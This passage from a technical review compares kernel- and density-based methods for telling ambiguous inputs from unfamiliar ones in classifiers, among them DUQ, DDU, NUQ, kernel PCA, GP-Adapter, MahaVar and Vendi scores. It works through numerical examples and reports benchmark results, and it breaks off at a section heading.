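
The loss function explains why DUQ cannot reliably separate the two kinds of input. Suppose inputs at x belong to class c with probability p. The average loss for that class is

−p log K_c − (1 − p) log(1 − K_c).

The derivative of the loss with respect to K_c is −p/K_c + (1 − p)/(1 − K_c), which is zero when K_c = p. The loss is therefore lowest when every score equals the probability of its class. DUQ's formula doesn't require the scores to sum to one, but training pushes them towards that sum on familiar inputs.

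If people label an input A half the time and B half the time, its ideal score is 0.5 for each class. A kernel value of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1.18σ from the centroid, where distance is the root mean squared difference. An unknown input 1.18σ from both centroids therefore gets the same two scores. The sum of the scores separates the ambiguous input only from inputs that are much further from the centroids.

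MDD-KM avoids this because it computes the kernel distance to each class from that class's samples alone, so the shared whistle is close to both species. DUQ's training instead lowers the blackbird score wherever great tits also occur.

Middling scores are common among OOD inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, most familiar photographs had a highest kernel value close to 1, while the values for images of house numbers were spread fairly evenly across the range. Some CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs are impossible to tell apart at such low resolution, so they can get middling scores too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs. Their AUROC figures compare only familiar and OOD images, so they don't separately measure confusion between ambiguous and OOD images.

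The method for choosing λ may encourage low scores for ambiguous inputs. For CIFAR-10, λ was set to the value with which the score best separated correct answers from errors on familiar photographs. This is a sensible way to choose λ without using any OOD images, but many of those errors come from ambiguity, so a score that does well on this task has to be low for ambiguous inputs too.

### DDU's two separate scores

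Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, divide the work between two scores. Their method, DDU, keeps the softmax layer and has four steps:

1. Train a softmax network whose design discourages feature collapse.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, using the mean and covariance of its training samples.
3. For a new input, add up the class densities, each weighted by the share of training samples in its class. If the total is low, call the input unknown.
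4. If the total is high, use the softmax entropy. High entropy means that the input is ambiguous, and low entropy means that the classifier can answer.

In effect, DDU applies the distance reject and ambiguity reject of the 1990s to learned features. It uses no kernel, but each class density falls as the Mahalanobis distance from the class mean grows, so the density serves the same purpose as a kernel distance. DDU keeps the two scores separate because, as Mukhoti and colleagues show, the Gaussians that best describe where the features lie need not give the best class probabilities. In an artificial example with 4% of the labels wrong, the Gaussians fitted to the features and labels together gave one ambiguous point an almost certain label.

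The network in the first step has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output to give x + g(x). If g changes at most L times as fast as x, and L is below 1, the distance between two inputs after the layer is at least 1 − L times the distance before it. Spectral normalisation keeps L down by limiting how much a layer can stretch its input. In the experiments with digits, however, this limit was 3, which is too high to guarantee that L is below 1, so the evidence that the design prevents collapse there is empirical.

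### The test on Dirty-MNIST

Most image collections contain few inputs that people would call ambiguous, so Mukhoti and colleagues made some. They blended the internal representations of two MNIST digits in an image-generating network, then turned the blend back into a picture that might pass for either digit. They drew several labels for each picture at random from the probabilities given by an ensemble of digit classifiers, and used the same ensemble to discard junk pictures. Dirty-MNIST combines equal numbers of ambiguous pictures and ordinary digits, with 120,000 pictures in total for training and 20,000 for testing.

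The researchers trained three networks on this collection and used Fashion-MNIST as the source of OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC for separating clear and ambiguous digits from clothing.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early design | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16, without residual connections | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with residual connections and spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

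Softmax entropy does about equally badly in all three networks because ambiguous digits and clothing can both have high entropy. Density separates the clothing almost perfectly, but only with ResNet-18. With LeNet it does worse than entropy, which fits the idea that the network maps many pictures of clothing to the same features as digits. The networks also differ in size and layout, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

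The densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlap, as they should, and softmax entropy then separates the two groups. The evidence for this separation is weaker. Mukhoti and colleagues show it with histograms and report no detection rate for ambiguous digits. They also drew the labels from the softmax outputs of digit classifiers and used softmax entropy to balance the selection, which favours a detector based on softmax entropy. People might not find the same digits ambiguous.

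A second experiment tests whether the distinction is useful. A network started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly requested labels for five more from a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When it requested the inputs with the highest softmax entropy, its accuracy peaked at about 50%, because it wasted labels on ambiguous digits, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn. When it requested those with the lowest feature density, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labelled digits. DUQ also did clearly worse than DDU.

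On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as OOD inputs, DDU reached an AUROC of 0.979 with a large residual network. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.977, a single softmax network 0.944 and DUQ 0.937. Feature density without spectral normalisation still reached 0.961, so residual connections seem to matter more than the normalisation here. DDU did much worse on ImageNet-O, which contains photographs from classes outside the standard ImageNet list. With a ResNet-50 it reached 0.594, compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy. A nearly perfect result on digits and clothing therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a method will detect unfamiliar objects in varied photographs.

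### NUQ's kernel-weighted labels

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, derive both kinds of uncertainty from one kernel calculation. Their method, NUQ, estimates the probability of class c as the kernel values of the class's samples divided by the kernel values of all samples:

p(c | x) = Σ_{i in c} k(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

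These are the normalised kernel sums from the earlier four-sample example, calculated on the features of a trained network. The aleatoric score is one minus the highest class probability, the same quantity as in Chow's rule. The epistemic score estimates how far the class probabilities may be from the truth. Apart from constants, it is the square root of

max_c p(c | x)(1 − p(c | x)) / density(x).

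The formula comes from a standard large-sample result. Its numerator is the label variance, which is highest when two classes are equally likely. An estimated probability is less certain when the nearby labels disagree or when there are few of them.

The four-sample example shows what happens away from the data. Class A has samples at 0 and 1, class B has samples at 2 and 3, and the sum of all four kernel values serves as the density.

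| Input x | Label variance | Sum of kernel values | Variance divided by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 1.66 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.77 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.0000001 | 0.00012 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻²² | 24 million |

The input at 6 resembles none of the samples, yet its epistemic score is lower than that of the input at 0.5, midway between two samples of class A. The label variance at 6 is almost zero because the nearest sample belongs to class B and outweighs the others. The epistemic score is meant to correct the false certainty of normalised scores, but it has the same problem here. The aleatoric score at 6 is also close to zero, so adding the two scores doesn't help. The kernel distances at 6, by contrast, round to 1.00 for both classes.

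Further out, the density shrinks faster than the variance, so the ratio becomes very large. To the right of the samples, the ratio is roughly exp(x² − 10x + 17), which is smallest at x = 5. Every input between 2.5 and about 7.1 looks safer than the input at 2.5, which lies midway between the two samples of class B. A test based on this ratio can therefore accept moderately distant inputs while rejecting very distant ones.

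This can get worse when NUQ uses only an input's nearest neighbours, as it normally does to handle large datasets. About 20 neighbours are enough for good accuracy. If all the neighbours belong to one class, the published formula gives a label variance of exactly zero. The epistemic score is then zero however far away the neighbours are, unless the software adds a safeguard.

The theory doesn't cover such inputs. Kotelevskii and colleagues assume that inputs relate to labels in the same way in training and in use, and that only the frequency of different inputs changes. A nightjar breaks this assumption because neither available label is right. They also prove that abstaining according to NUQ approaches the best possible rule as the training data grows, but only at inputs where the density of training data is above zero.

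NUQ detected OOD images well, but not always because of the kernel. The next table gives the AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes. NUQ can estimate density with Gaussians, as DDU does, or with a kernel. LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and Smooth contains synthetic images.

| OOD images | Highest softmax probability | DDU | NUQ, Gaussian density | NUQ, kernel density |
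|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.797 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.844 |
| LSUN | 0.815 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.882 |
| Smooth | 0.766 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.855 |

With a Gaussian density, NUQ performs almost the same as DDU, so the label variance adds nothing measurable. With a kernel density, it still beats the softmax score but falls behind DDU on all three collections. On ImageNet, by contrast, NUQ did better with a kernel density than with a Gaussian. The paper's results table lists its AUROC as 0.824 on ImageNet-O and 0.995 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, compared with 0.741 and 0.801 for DDU. (The paper's discussion swaps the two collections' results.) Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that a single Gaussian is too simple for the features of an ImageNet class, while a kernel density can follow a more irregular shape.

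The kernel also helped when labelled text was scarce. On a grammatical acceptability task with 1% of the training sentences, DDU ranked the classifier's errors much worse than the highest softmax probability did. NUQ matched or beat the softmax baseline at every training size. DDU has to estimate the many entries of a covariance matrix from a few samples, while NUQ with a kernel density doesn't need a covariance matrix.

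None of the image experiments tests whether NUQ separates ambiguous inputs from unknown ones. The OOD comparisons use only the epistemic score. Only a simulation checks both scores. It uses 5,000 points from three one-dimensional Gaussians, so the true class probabilities are known, and the estimates follow them well.

### Kernel PCA and the failure of the plain Gaussian kernel

The kernel can also be unsuitable for a network's features, as *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) shows using kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). This method finds the directions in the kernel's feature space along which the training samples vary most. Its score is the reconstruction error, the length of the part of a new input that lies outside those directions.

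This resembles the kernel distance, except that kernel PCA subtracts the mean of the samples, keeps only the main directions instead of the whole span, and pools the samples of all classes. A pooled score can flag an unknown input, but it cannot show that an input fits two classes. A classifier would need a second score for that, as in DDU.

Fang and colleagues applied several kernels to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged the results over four collections of OOD photographs: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures.

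| Kernel | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PCA) | 84.4% | 0.575 |
| Gaussian | 94.9% | 0.506 |
| Cosine | 58.4% | 0.839 |
| Cosine followed by Gaussian | 48.6% | 0.875 |

Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%, so the plain Gaussian kernel was useless here. The cosine kernel divides every feature vector by its length and compares only directions. The best kernel applies the Gaussian formula after this division, which gives

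k(z, z′) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between the two feature vectors and γ sets how quickly similarity falls.

The follow-up by Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), also titled *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attributes the benefit of the cosine step to the lengths of the feature vectors. Familiar and OOD inputs tend to have vectors of different lengths, so their means lie far apart. PCA subtracts the familiar mean from every input because the OOD mean is unknown, and this misplaces the OOD inputs relative to the main directions. Giving all vectors the same length brings the two means closer together.

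This explains why ordinary PCA does badly, but the Gaussian kernel may also have failed for a simpler reason. If the length-scale is too short for the distances between unnormalised features, all pairs of inputs are almost equally dissimilar, and detection falls to chance. The published search over γ covers only the combined kernel, so a better setting might have improved the plain Gaussian kernel's results somewhat.

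As shown earlier, MDD-KM's method of fitting the length-scale can break down when all feature vectors have unit length, as they do after the cosine step. Anyone who applies MDD-KM to normalised network features therefore needs another way to choose the length-scale.

Exact kernel PCA on ImageNet would require a table of similarities between 1.28 million training samples. Fang and colleagues replace the Gaussian kernel with 4,096 random cosine functions whose products approximate it. Scoring an image then takes about 0.09 milliseconds and 29 megabytes of storage. Searching all training samples for the nearest neighbours takes about 16 milliseconds and 20 gigabytes, and it had a higher average FPR95, 54.0%.

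The kernel's benefit depends on which detection score the reconstruction error is combined with. Multiplying the error into the energy score, which summarises the network's raw outputs, gave an FPR95 of 49.5% with linear PCA and 32.7% with the combined kernel. With ReAct, a stronger detector that clips unusually large features, the FPR95 was 18.7% with linear PCA and 17.7% with the combined kernel. The linear version in these comparisons already divides the error by the length of the feature vector, which gives it part of the benefit of the cosine step.

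The 2025 work also approximates the kernel from a small set of training samples, called landmarks. Fang and colleagues choose the samples that the network is least confident about, rather than random ones. Low-confidence samples tend to lie near the edge of the familiar data, where random landmarks leave the largest gaps. Adding landmarks there lowers the reconstruction error of familiar but unusual inputs, so a stricter threshold can still accept them. A possible drawback is that low-confidence samples can also be mislabelled, and a stray landmark makes nearby inputs look familiar.

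Landmarks also carry the risk described earlier for approximations that replace k(x, x). An input unlike every landmark maps to a point near zero, so its reconstruction error stops growing with distance. Normalising the features limits this problem because unit vectors are at most 2 apart, which keeps every similarity at or above exp(−4γ).

### Non-negative weights and curved data

The kernel distance d_c(x) rebuilds an input from weighted samples, and the weights can be negative. Negative weights let a Gaussian kernel extrapolate beyond the samples. In the four-sample example, the best weights for an input at 2 are 0.42 on class A's sample at 1 and −0.14 on its sample at 0. This extrapolation is also why adding a sample at 0.5 lowered d_A(2) from 0.85 to 0.73 earlier.

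Non-negative kernel regression solves the same problem but forbids negative weights. d_A(2) is then 0.86 both with and without the extra sample, because the best solution uses only the sample at 1. The score at 0.5, between class A's two original samples, remains 0.11 because both of its weights were already positive. The restriction never lowers a score, so it makes the classifier less likely to mistake a distant input for a class member. If the calculation runs separately for each class, an input close to samples of two classes still fits both. The method requires solving a small optimisation problem for every input and class instead of applying a fixed formula.

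Straight-line distance has a different weakness. Fang and colleagues give the example of familiar data that form a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral. A point in the empty space between two turns is close to the data in a straight line but isn't on the sheet, so a detector based on straight-line distance can accept it. A geodesic kernel measures distance along the sheet instead, so points on neighbouring turns are treated as far apart. It still needs a rule for measuring the distance to a point off the sheet, and the result for an unknown input depends on that rule.

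## Experiments on the features of large pretrained models

The networks behind DUQ and DDU learned only from the known classes, so their training had to discourage feature collapse. Large pretrained models learn from much more varied data. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with captions from the web. Those captions probably mention both nightjars and blackbirds, so the training encourages CLIP to give the two birds different features.

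In 2025 and 2026, several groups returned to computing a separate score for each class, now using features from frozen (unchanged) networks. Here an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so CLIP may well have seen photographs of the plants that the experiments below count as OOD.

CLIP represents images and texts as vectors of length 1 in a shared space. It can classify a photograph without labelled examples by measuring how similar the photograph's vector is to those of phrases such as "a photo of a blackbird". A method called MCM applies softmax to these similarities and treats an image as OOD if the highest result is low.

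### One Gaussian process per class

GP-Adapter, the method of Saito and colleagues, adds a few labelled images per class to this comparison. It has five steps:

1. For each class, fit a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel to the vectors of up to 16 images, with every target equal to 1.
2. Fit a second process with a linear kernel to the vectors of seven text prompts that name the class.
3. For a new image, compute both predictive means and both variances for every class. The combined mean is 0.15 times the image mean plus 0.85 times the text mean, and the combined variance uses the squares of these weights.
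4. Apply softmax to the combined means and take the highest probability.
5. Multiply that probability by 1 + (v_max − v_min) / (v_max + v_min), where v_max and v_min are the largest and smallest combined variances over all classes. If the product is below a threshold, call the image OOD.

The image variance in the third step differs only in scale from the kernel distance d_c(x) of MDD-KM, computed on CLIP features. The text process uses a different kernel because image and text vectors form separate clusters in the shared space.

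The main experiment used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes. The OOD inputs came from four collections: one of plants, two of scenes and one of textures. The table gives averages over the four collections. Every method except MCM used 16 labelled images per class. CoOp and LoCoOp are prompt-learning methods, which replace the wording of the prompts with numbers fitted to the labelled images. LoCoOp also uses image backgrounds to improve OOD detection.

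| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.8% | 0.908 |
| CoOp | 37.2% | 0.916 |
| LoCoOp | 33.4% | 0.929 |
| GP-Adapter | 36.0% | 0.921 |
| GP-Adapter with CoOp prompts | 31.4% | 0.932 |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp prompts | 30.2% | 0.936 |

On its own, GP-Adapter had a lower FPR95 than LoCoOp on plants (15.8% against 23.8%) but a higher one on textures and both collections of scenes. Adding it to LoCoOp gave the best average in this experiment, but not in a smaller one with 100 ImageNet classes, where the AUROC was 0.969 with GP-Adapter and 0.970 without it. Saito and colleagues measured classification accuracy and OOD detection, but did not test ambiguous images.

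The choice of pretrained model can matter as much as the score. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results on the same four collections for a plain nearest-neighbour score on features from DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. Its average AUROC was 0.922 and its FPR95 was 28.3%. This simpler score on different features matched GP-Adapter's AUROC and accepted fewer OOD images.

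*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) describes a method that fits a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class to features from DINOv3. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as OOD inputs, the method's FPR95 was 0.8%, compared with 2.6% for the better baseline. However, its uncertainty term is the same for every class, so it can indicate that an image is unfamiliar but not which classes the image resembles.

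### The spread of scores across classes

GP-Adapter's fifth step relies on a familiar image being close to one class and far from the rest, while an OOD image is far from all of them. Saito and colleagues found that the range of variances separated the two groups better than the variance of the predicted class alone.

The four-sample example shows how much we can learn from this range. Class A has samples at 0 and 1, and class B has samples at 2 and 3. The next table gives the factor from the fifth step, calculated from the image variances alone, with the same kernel for every class. The last column adds a distant class C with samples at 10 and 11.

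| Input x | Factor with classes A and B | Factor with classes A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, inside class A | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 1.5, midway between A and B | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| 6, far from all samples | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With two classes, the factor is the same for the ambiguous input and the unknown one, because the two variances are equal in both cases. The softmax probability is also 0.5 for both inputs, so the complete score cannot separate them. A recogniser for blackbirds and great tits, for example, could not use this score to tell the shared whistle from the nightjar.

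Class C solves it by providing a variance that is high for all three inputs. If the largest variance is 1 and the smallest is m, the factor simplifies to

1 + (1 − m) / (1 + m) = 2 / (1 + m).

This score depends only on m, the kernel distance to the nearest class. With 1,000 classes there is nearly always a distant one, so the spread adds little information beyond m. With two classes m is the better choice, since it is 0.36 at 1.5 and 1.00 at 6.

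The factor also doesn't reflect how many classes are close. An input at −0.5, just outside class A and far from the other classes, gets the same 1.48 as the input midway between A and B. The softmax probability differs, at 0.49 for the first input and 0.40 for the second. But GP-Adapter multiplies this probability by the factor, so a user can't tell from a low score whether the image fits several classes or none.

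MahaVar, described by Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, uses the variance of the distances instead of their range. It measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the mean of each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Its familiarity score is

−(smallest distance) + α · (variance of the distances across classes),

where α is a small weight chosen with the help of OOD validation images. Kim and Yoon applied it to networks already trained on the known classes. In such networks, the features of each class tend to gather around their mean, and the class means tend to lie at equal distances from each other. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

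An idealised case with three classes shows how the variance behaves. Suppose the class means are the corners of an equilateral triangle on a circle of radius 1, and every feature vector also has length 1. The ambiguous input lies on the circle, midway between two corners. The unknown input is perpendicular to the triangle's plane.

| Input | Squared distances to the three means | Variance | GP-Adapter's factor on these distances |
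|---|---|---|---|
| Clear member | 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Ambiguous | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Unknown | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

The ambiguous input has the same variance as the clear member. By an identity in Kim and Yoon's paper, the variance depends only on how much of the feature vector lies in the space that the class means span, and the midpoint of two means lies entirely inside that space. The smallest distance distinguishes the clear member from the ambiguous input, and the variance distinguishes the ambiguous input from the unknown one, so the two numbers together could identify all three cases. MahaVar loses this information by adding them into one score.

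The identity also implies that the method can fail when an unknown input happens to lie in the triangle's plane, because that input gets the full variance of a class member. Kim and Yoon found that, on average, familiar images had more of their features in the space of the class means than OOD images did, in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes. Individual OOD images can still break this pattern.

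On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the smallest distance alone reached an AUROC of 0.878 and the variance alone 0.599. Adding the variance to the distance raised the AUROC to 0.886 and lowered FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. The AUROC gain was about 0.012 for the two networks with more than 1,000 features but 0.003 for ViT-B, whose 768 features are too few for the 1,000 class means to lie at equal distances.

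With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the variance term improved detection on average, lowering FPR95 from 49.6% to 45.6%, but made it worse for images of house numbers, where FPR95 rose from 60.2% to 83.9%. These experiments all concern OOD detection and don't test ambiguous images.

### Kernel settings from a handful of images

MDD-KM uses one kernel for all classes so that their distances are on the same scale. GP-Adapter loses this shared scale because it fits a separate length-scale and signal variance to each class, yet its fifth step compares the resulting variances directly.

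The signal variance sets the value that a class's variance approaches far from its samples. For a class with K images, GP-Adapter computes it as

(1/K) · 1ᵀK₀⁻¹1,

where K₀ is the matrix of similarities between the images and 1 is a column of ones. With 16 images, the result is 1 if none of them resemble each other and close to 1/16 if they are nearly identical. The image variance of an unknown input can therefore differ widely between classes, even though the input fits none of them.

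Suppose class C in the example has samples at 10 and 14 instead of 10 and 11. Its signal variance is then 1, while A and B each have a signal variance of 0.73. The factor for the unknown input at 6 rises from 1.00 to 1.16 only because C is more scattered than the other classes. Dividing each variance by its class's signal variance would remove this effect.

In the full method, the text variance may hide the image variance because its weight, 0.85², is 32 times the image variance's weight, 0.15². If the two variances are similar in size, the spread mostly reflects the prompts. Saito and colleagues do not report their separate contributions.

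The length-scale is harder to fit because constant targets favour ever longer length-scales. GP-Adapter tries values from 0.10 to 2.0, discards those whose log-likelihood exceeds a cap (normally −5), and keeps the best of the rest.

Most of the benefit of adding GP-Adapter to LoCoOp depends on this cap. Without it, the combination had an FPR95 of 33.1%, hardly better than the 33.4% of LoCoOp alone. FPR95 was about 30% with caps of 0 and −5, but 33.4% again with a cap of −10. If Saito and colleagues chose the cap by comparing results on the same OOD images, the reported gain is somewhat optimistic.

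A fixed cap also means something different for each number of images. Suppose every pair of images in a class is equally similar, with similarity r. Substituting the fitted signal variance into the log-likelihood gives

−(K/2)(1 + log 2π) − ((K − 1)/2) · log[(1 − r) / (1 + (K − 1)r)].

This rises with r, so the cap limits how similar the images can look under the kernel. With the cap at −5, r can be at most about 0.12 with four images per class, 0.39 with eight and 0.37 with sixteen. With one or two images, no length-scale satisfies the cap. Saito and colleagues raise the cap to 0 in those cases, citing numerical stability.

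The cap may partly explain how GP-Adapter's performance changes with the amount of data. The method was about as good as MCM with one, two or four images per class and consistently better from eight. It improved most between four and eight images, which is also where the cap stops forcing the kernel to treat members of a class as nearly unrelated. Adjusting the cap to the number of images would show how much of the improvement comes from the additional images.

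### Class probabilities as scores or as weights

In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) also model each class separately on frozen features, from CLIP and a similar model called SigLIP. They fit a Gaussian distribution to each class, with as few as ten images. Ten images are too few to determine the spread in hundreds of directions, so the researchers first reduce the features to the 128 directions in which the whole training set varies most.

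They then apply softmax to the log densities of all classes and average the result for the predicted class with CLIP's highest probability. As with the nightjar recordings, the softmax removes the evidence that an image fits no class.

The method suits Lin and colleagues' task of finding classification errors on images from known classes. It did better than existing methods on all five image datasets they tried. Many such errors come from images that resemble two classes, so this test is closer to detecting ambiguity than OOD detection is, but it doesn't distinguish errors caused by ambiguity from other errors. The comparison did not include images from unknown classes.

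Class probabilities can also serve as weights on separate class scores, which keeps the evidence that softmax would remove. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a measure of diversity. The version of the Vendi Score that they use for single classes is

n² / Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all pairs of the n samples, including each sample paired with itself. It behaves like a count of distinct items. If all the samples are identical it is 1, and if none resemble each other it is n. An input is novel to a class if adding it makes the class much more diverse.

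In the four-sample example, classes A and B each have a diversity of 1.76. The table shows the diversity after adding one input.

| Input x | Class A with x | Class B with x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The input at 0.5 makes class A less diverse because it duplicates what the class already contains. The ambiguous input increases the diversity of both classes a little, and the unknown one increases it by almost a whole item in each. The method multiplies the change in the logarithm of each class's diversity by a power of that class's softmax probability, adjusts for class size, and sums the results over the most probable classes. With equal probabilities, the average change is 0.13 for the ambiguous input and 0.45 for the unknown one, so the score separates them even with two classes. An overconfident softmax does less harm here, because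 the diversity of the class that gets all the weight still increases a lot.

The published version is simpler than this example. It uses the cosine kernel and keeps only the main direction of each class's features, which makes it fast. With a ResNet-50, classifying and scoring an image took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 65 milliseconds for RMDS++, a Mahalanobis-based method. An optional term subtracts the image's novelty relative to the whole training set.

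On ImageNet, the Vendi method had an average AUROC of 0.885 and an average FPR95 of 39.0% across three networks trained on ImageNet's classes. RMDS++ was next, with 0.868 and 45.1%. Most of this lead seems to come from the weighting, because the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distances rose to 0.883 when Pasarkar and Dieng applied the same probability weights to them. The diversity measure's clearest advantage over the weighted distances is speed.

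The method also needs little data. The average AUROC was 0.890 with 1% of the training images, or about 13 per class, and 0.886 with all of them, a difference well within the variation between runs. However, the networks themselves had already learned from the full ImageNet training set, so this setting differs from that of GP-Adapter with 16 images. Pasarkar and Dieng chose the method's settings using images of random noise, so they needed no real OOD images, though noise may poorly represent the inputs a classifier receives in use.

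MahaVar and the Vendi method were tested on the same five OOD collections, and neither is clearly better. The Vendi method had the higher AUROC with a ResNet-50 (0.893 against 0.882), while MahaVar had the higher AUROC with a ViT-B (0.882 against 0.875). On SSB-Hard, whose classes were chosen to resemble ImageNet's, both accepted about 76% of the OOD images on average. Pasarkar and Dieng, too, tested only OOD detection.

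### Nearest neighbours within each class

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, propose a score that needs only distances. They use a network's raw outputs as features and measure how far an input is from its kth nearest neighbour, both overall and within each class. The score is

(distance overall) + (distance in the nearest class) − (average distance in the other classes),

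and a high value means that the input is probably OOD. Raina and Schmah intend it to penalise both unfamiliar inputs and inputs close to many classes, so it combines the two cases by design.

With k = 1, the ambiguous input at 1.5 in the four-sample example scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. An input at 4.5 is 1.5 away from the nearest sample, and its kernel distance from class B is 0.99, but it scores 1.5 + 1.5 − 3.5 = −0.5, the same as the input at 0.5, a clear member of class A. The subtraction lowers its score because it is far from class A, even though it is far from class B too. A threshold that accepts clear members of class A would accept this input and reject the ambiguous one.

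The score nevertheless worked well for OOD detection in some experiments. Raina and Schmah trained small networks on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits and tested them on images of clothing and on three collections of other characters. They compared ordinary networks with Bayesian ones, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight. For the Bayesian networks, they averaged the raw outputs over 500 versions of the weights.

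With 1,000 digits, the class-based score raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.870 for the ordinary network and from 0.865 to 0.938 for the Bayesian one. With 500 digits, 50 of each, it lowered the ordinary network's average from 0.860 to 0.849. The advantage with very little data therefore depends on the Bayesian network as well as the score.

A second experiment adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so the features were pretrained but not frozen. The class-based score reached 0.909 with the Bayesian version, below the 0.926 of a score that takes the largest averaged raw output. Neither experiment tests ambiguous inputs separately, and a score designed to rank them as strange could not identify them as ambiguous.

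### Confidence bounds that widen where samples are few

Another approach keeps the class probability but adds an interval around it. Iversen, Duan and Hagelskjær (2026), in *Estimation of Confidence Bounds in Binary Classification*, adapt the Wilson score interval, a standard way to put bounds on a proportion. If a share p of n trials succeeded, its bounds are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

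where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Iversen and colleagues treat the training samples near an input as the trials and use a Gaussian kernel to give closer samples more weight. They call the method Wilson score kernel density classification.

The next table uses invented sample counts for the bird recogniser. Each count is a sum of kernel values, so a distant sample adds very little.

| Recording | Nearby samples (blackbird / great tit) | Bounds on the probability of blackbird |
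|---|---|---|
| Blackbird song | 100 / 0 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Shared whistle | 50 / 50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Nightjar | 0.001 / 0.00001 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

Dividing the nightjar's two counts by their total gives a 99% probability of blackbird, the same false certainty that affects NUQ at moderate distances. The bounds correct this because they are wide when the total count is close to zero. They also distinguish the nightjar from the whistle, whose bounds are narrow and centred on one half. A classifier could use the position of the bounds to recognise ambiguity and their width to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

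The published decision rule uses the bounds differently. It answers 1 if the lower bound is above a required success rate such as 0.95, 0 if the upper bound is below that rate, and "unknown" otherwise. With blackbird as class 1, the whistle's upper bound is 0.60, so the rule answers 0, meaning great tit. The rule makes more sense for the robot assembly task that Iversen and colleagues have in mind, where 1 means that a part is correctly in place and a fifty-fifty case should count as a failure. A bird recogniser would need to name a class only when the lower bound for that class is at least 0.95, and would then abstain on both the whistle and the nightjar.

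Iversen and colleagues tested how well the bounds select reliable answers on banknotes, pictures of cats and dogs, chest X-rays, and photographs of a robot's work. Performance was similar to that of Gaussian-process classification, but fitting the kernel to 4,000 X-rays took 1.5 seconds, compared with 525 for the Gaussian process. Neither method could classify any of the X-rays with the required 95% confidence. The experiments include no inputs from unknown classes and do not assess ambiguous inputs separately, so the table's distinction between the two remains untested.

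The test on robot photographs is the only one that uses frozen features from a large pretrained model. It used 303 photographs, each with 768 DINOv3 features. Before applying the kernel, Iversen and colleagues reduced these features either to three numbers with UMAP or to a single class probability with logistic regression. With UMAP, precision was far below 95% among answers whose bounds implied at least 95%. They traced the problem to the fitting procedure, which had so few images that it chose a length-scale that was much too long. Distant samples therefore counted as nearby evidence, and the bounds became too narrow.

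## How the methods are measured and compared

The tests of GP-Adapter, MahaVar and the Vendi method all report AUROC and FPR95, which compare familiar inputs with OOD ones. Ambiguous inputs affect these figures only if the familiar test set contains some. Suppose a detector ranks clear blackbird and great tit songs as familiar, nightjars as strange, and a whistle that both species share as stranger still. With no whistles among the familiar test recordings, AUROC is 1 and FPR95 is 0%. If 4% of them are whistles, AUROC falls to 0.96 and FPR95 stays at 0%. If 10% are whistles, AUROC falls to 0.90 and FPR95 rises to 100%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar recordings must accept half the whistles, and therefore every nightjar, since nightjars rank as less strange than whistles.

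In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) recall a hypothesis by Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) about large image collections. Under this hypothesis, a network spreads its probability over the many classes that look alike, so even the highest probability for an ordinary photograph can be low just because its exact class is hard to determine. In some tests on large collections, using the highest raw output instead of the highest probability improved AUROC by more than 0.10. The difference was minor on CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes.

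### Risk-coverage curves

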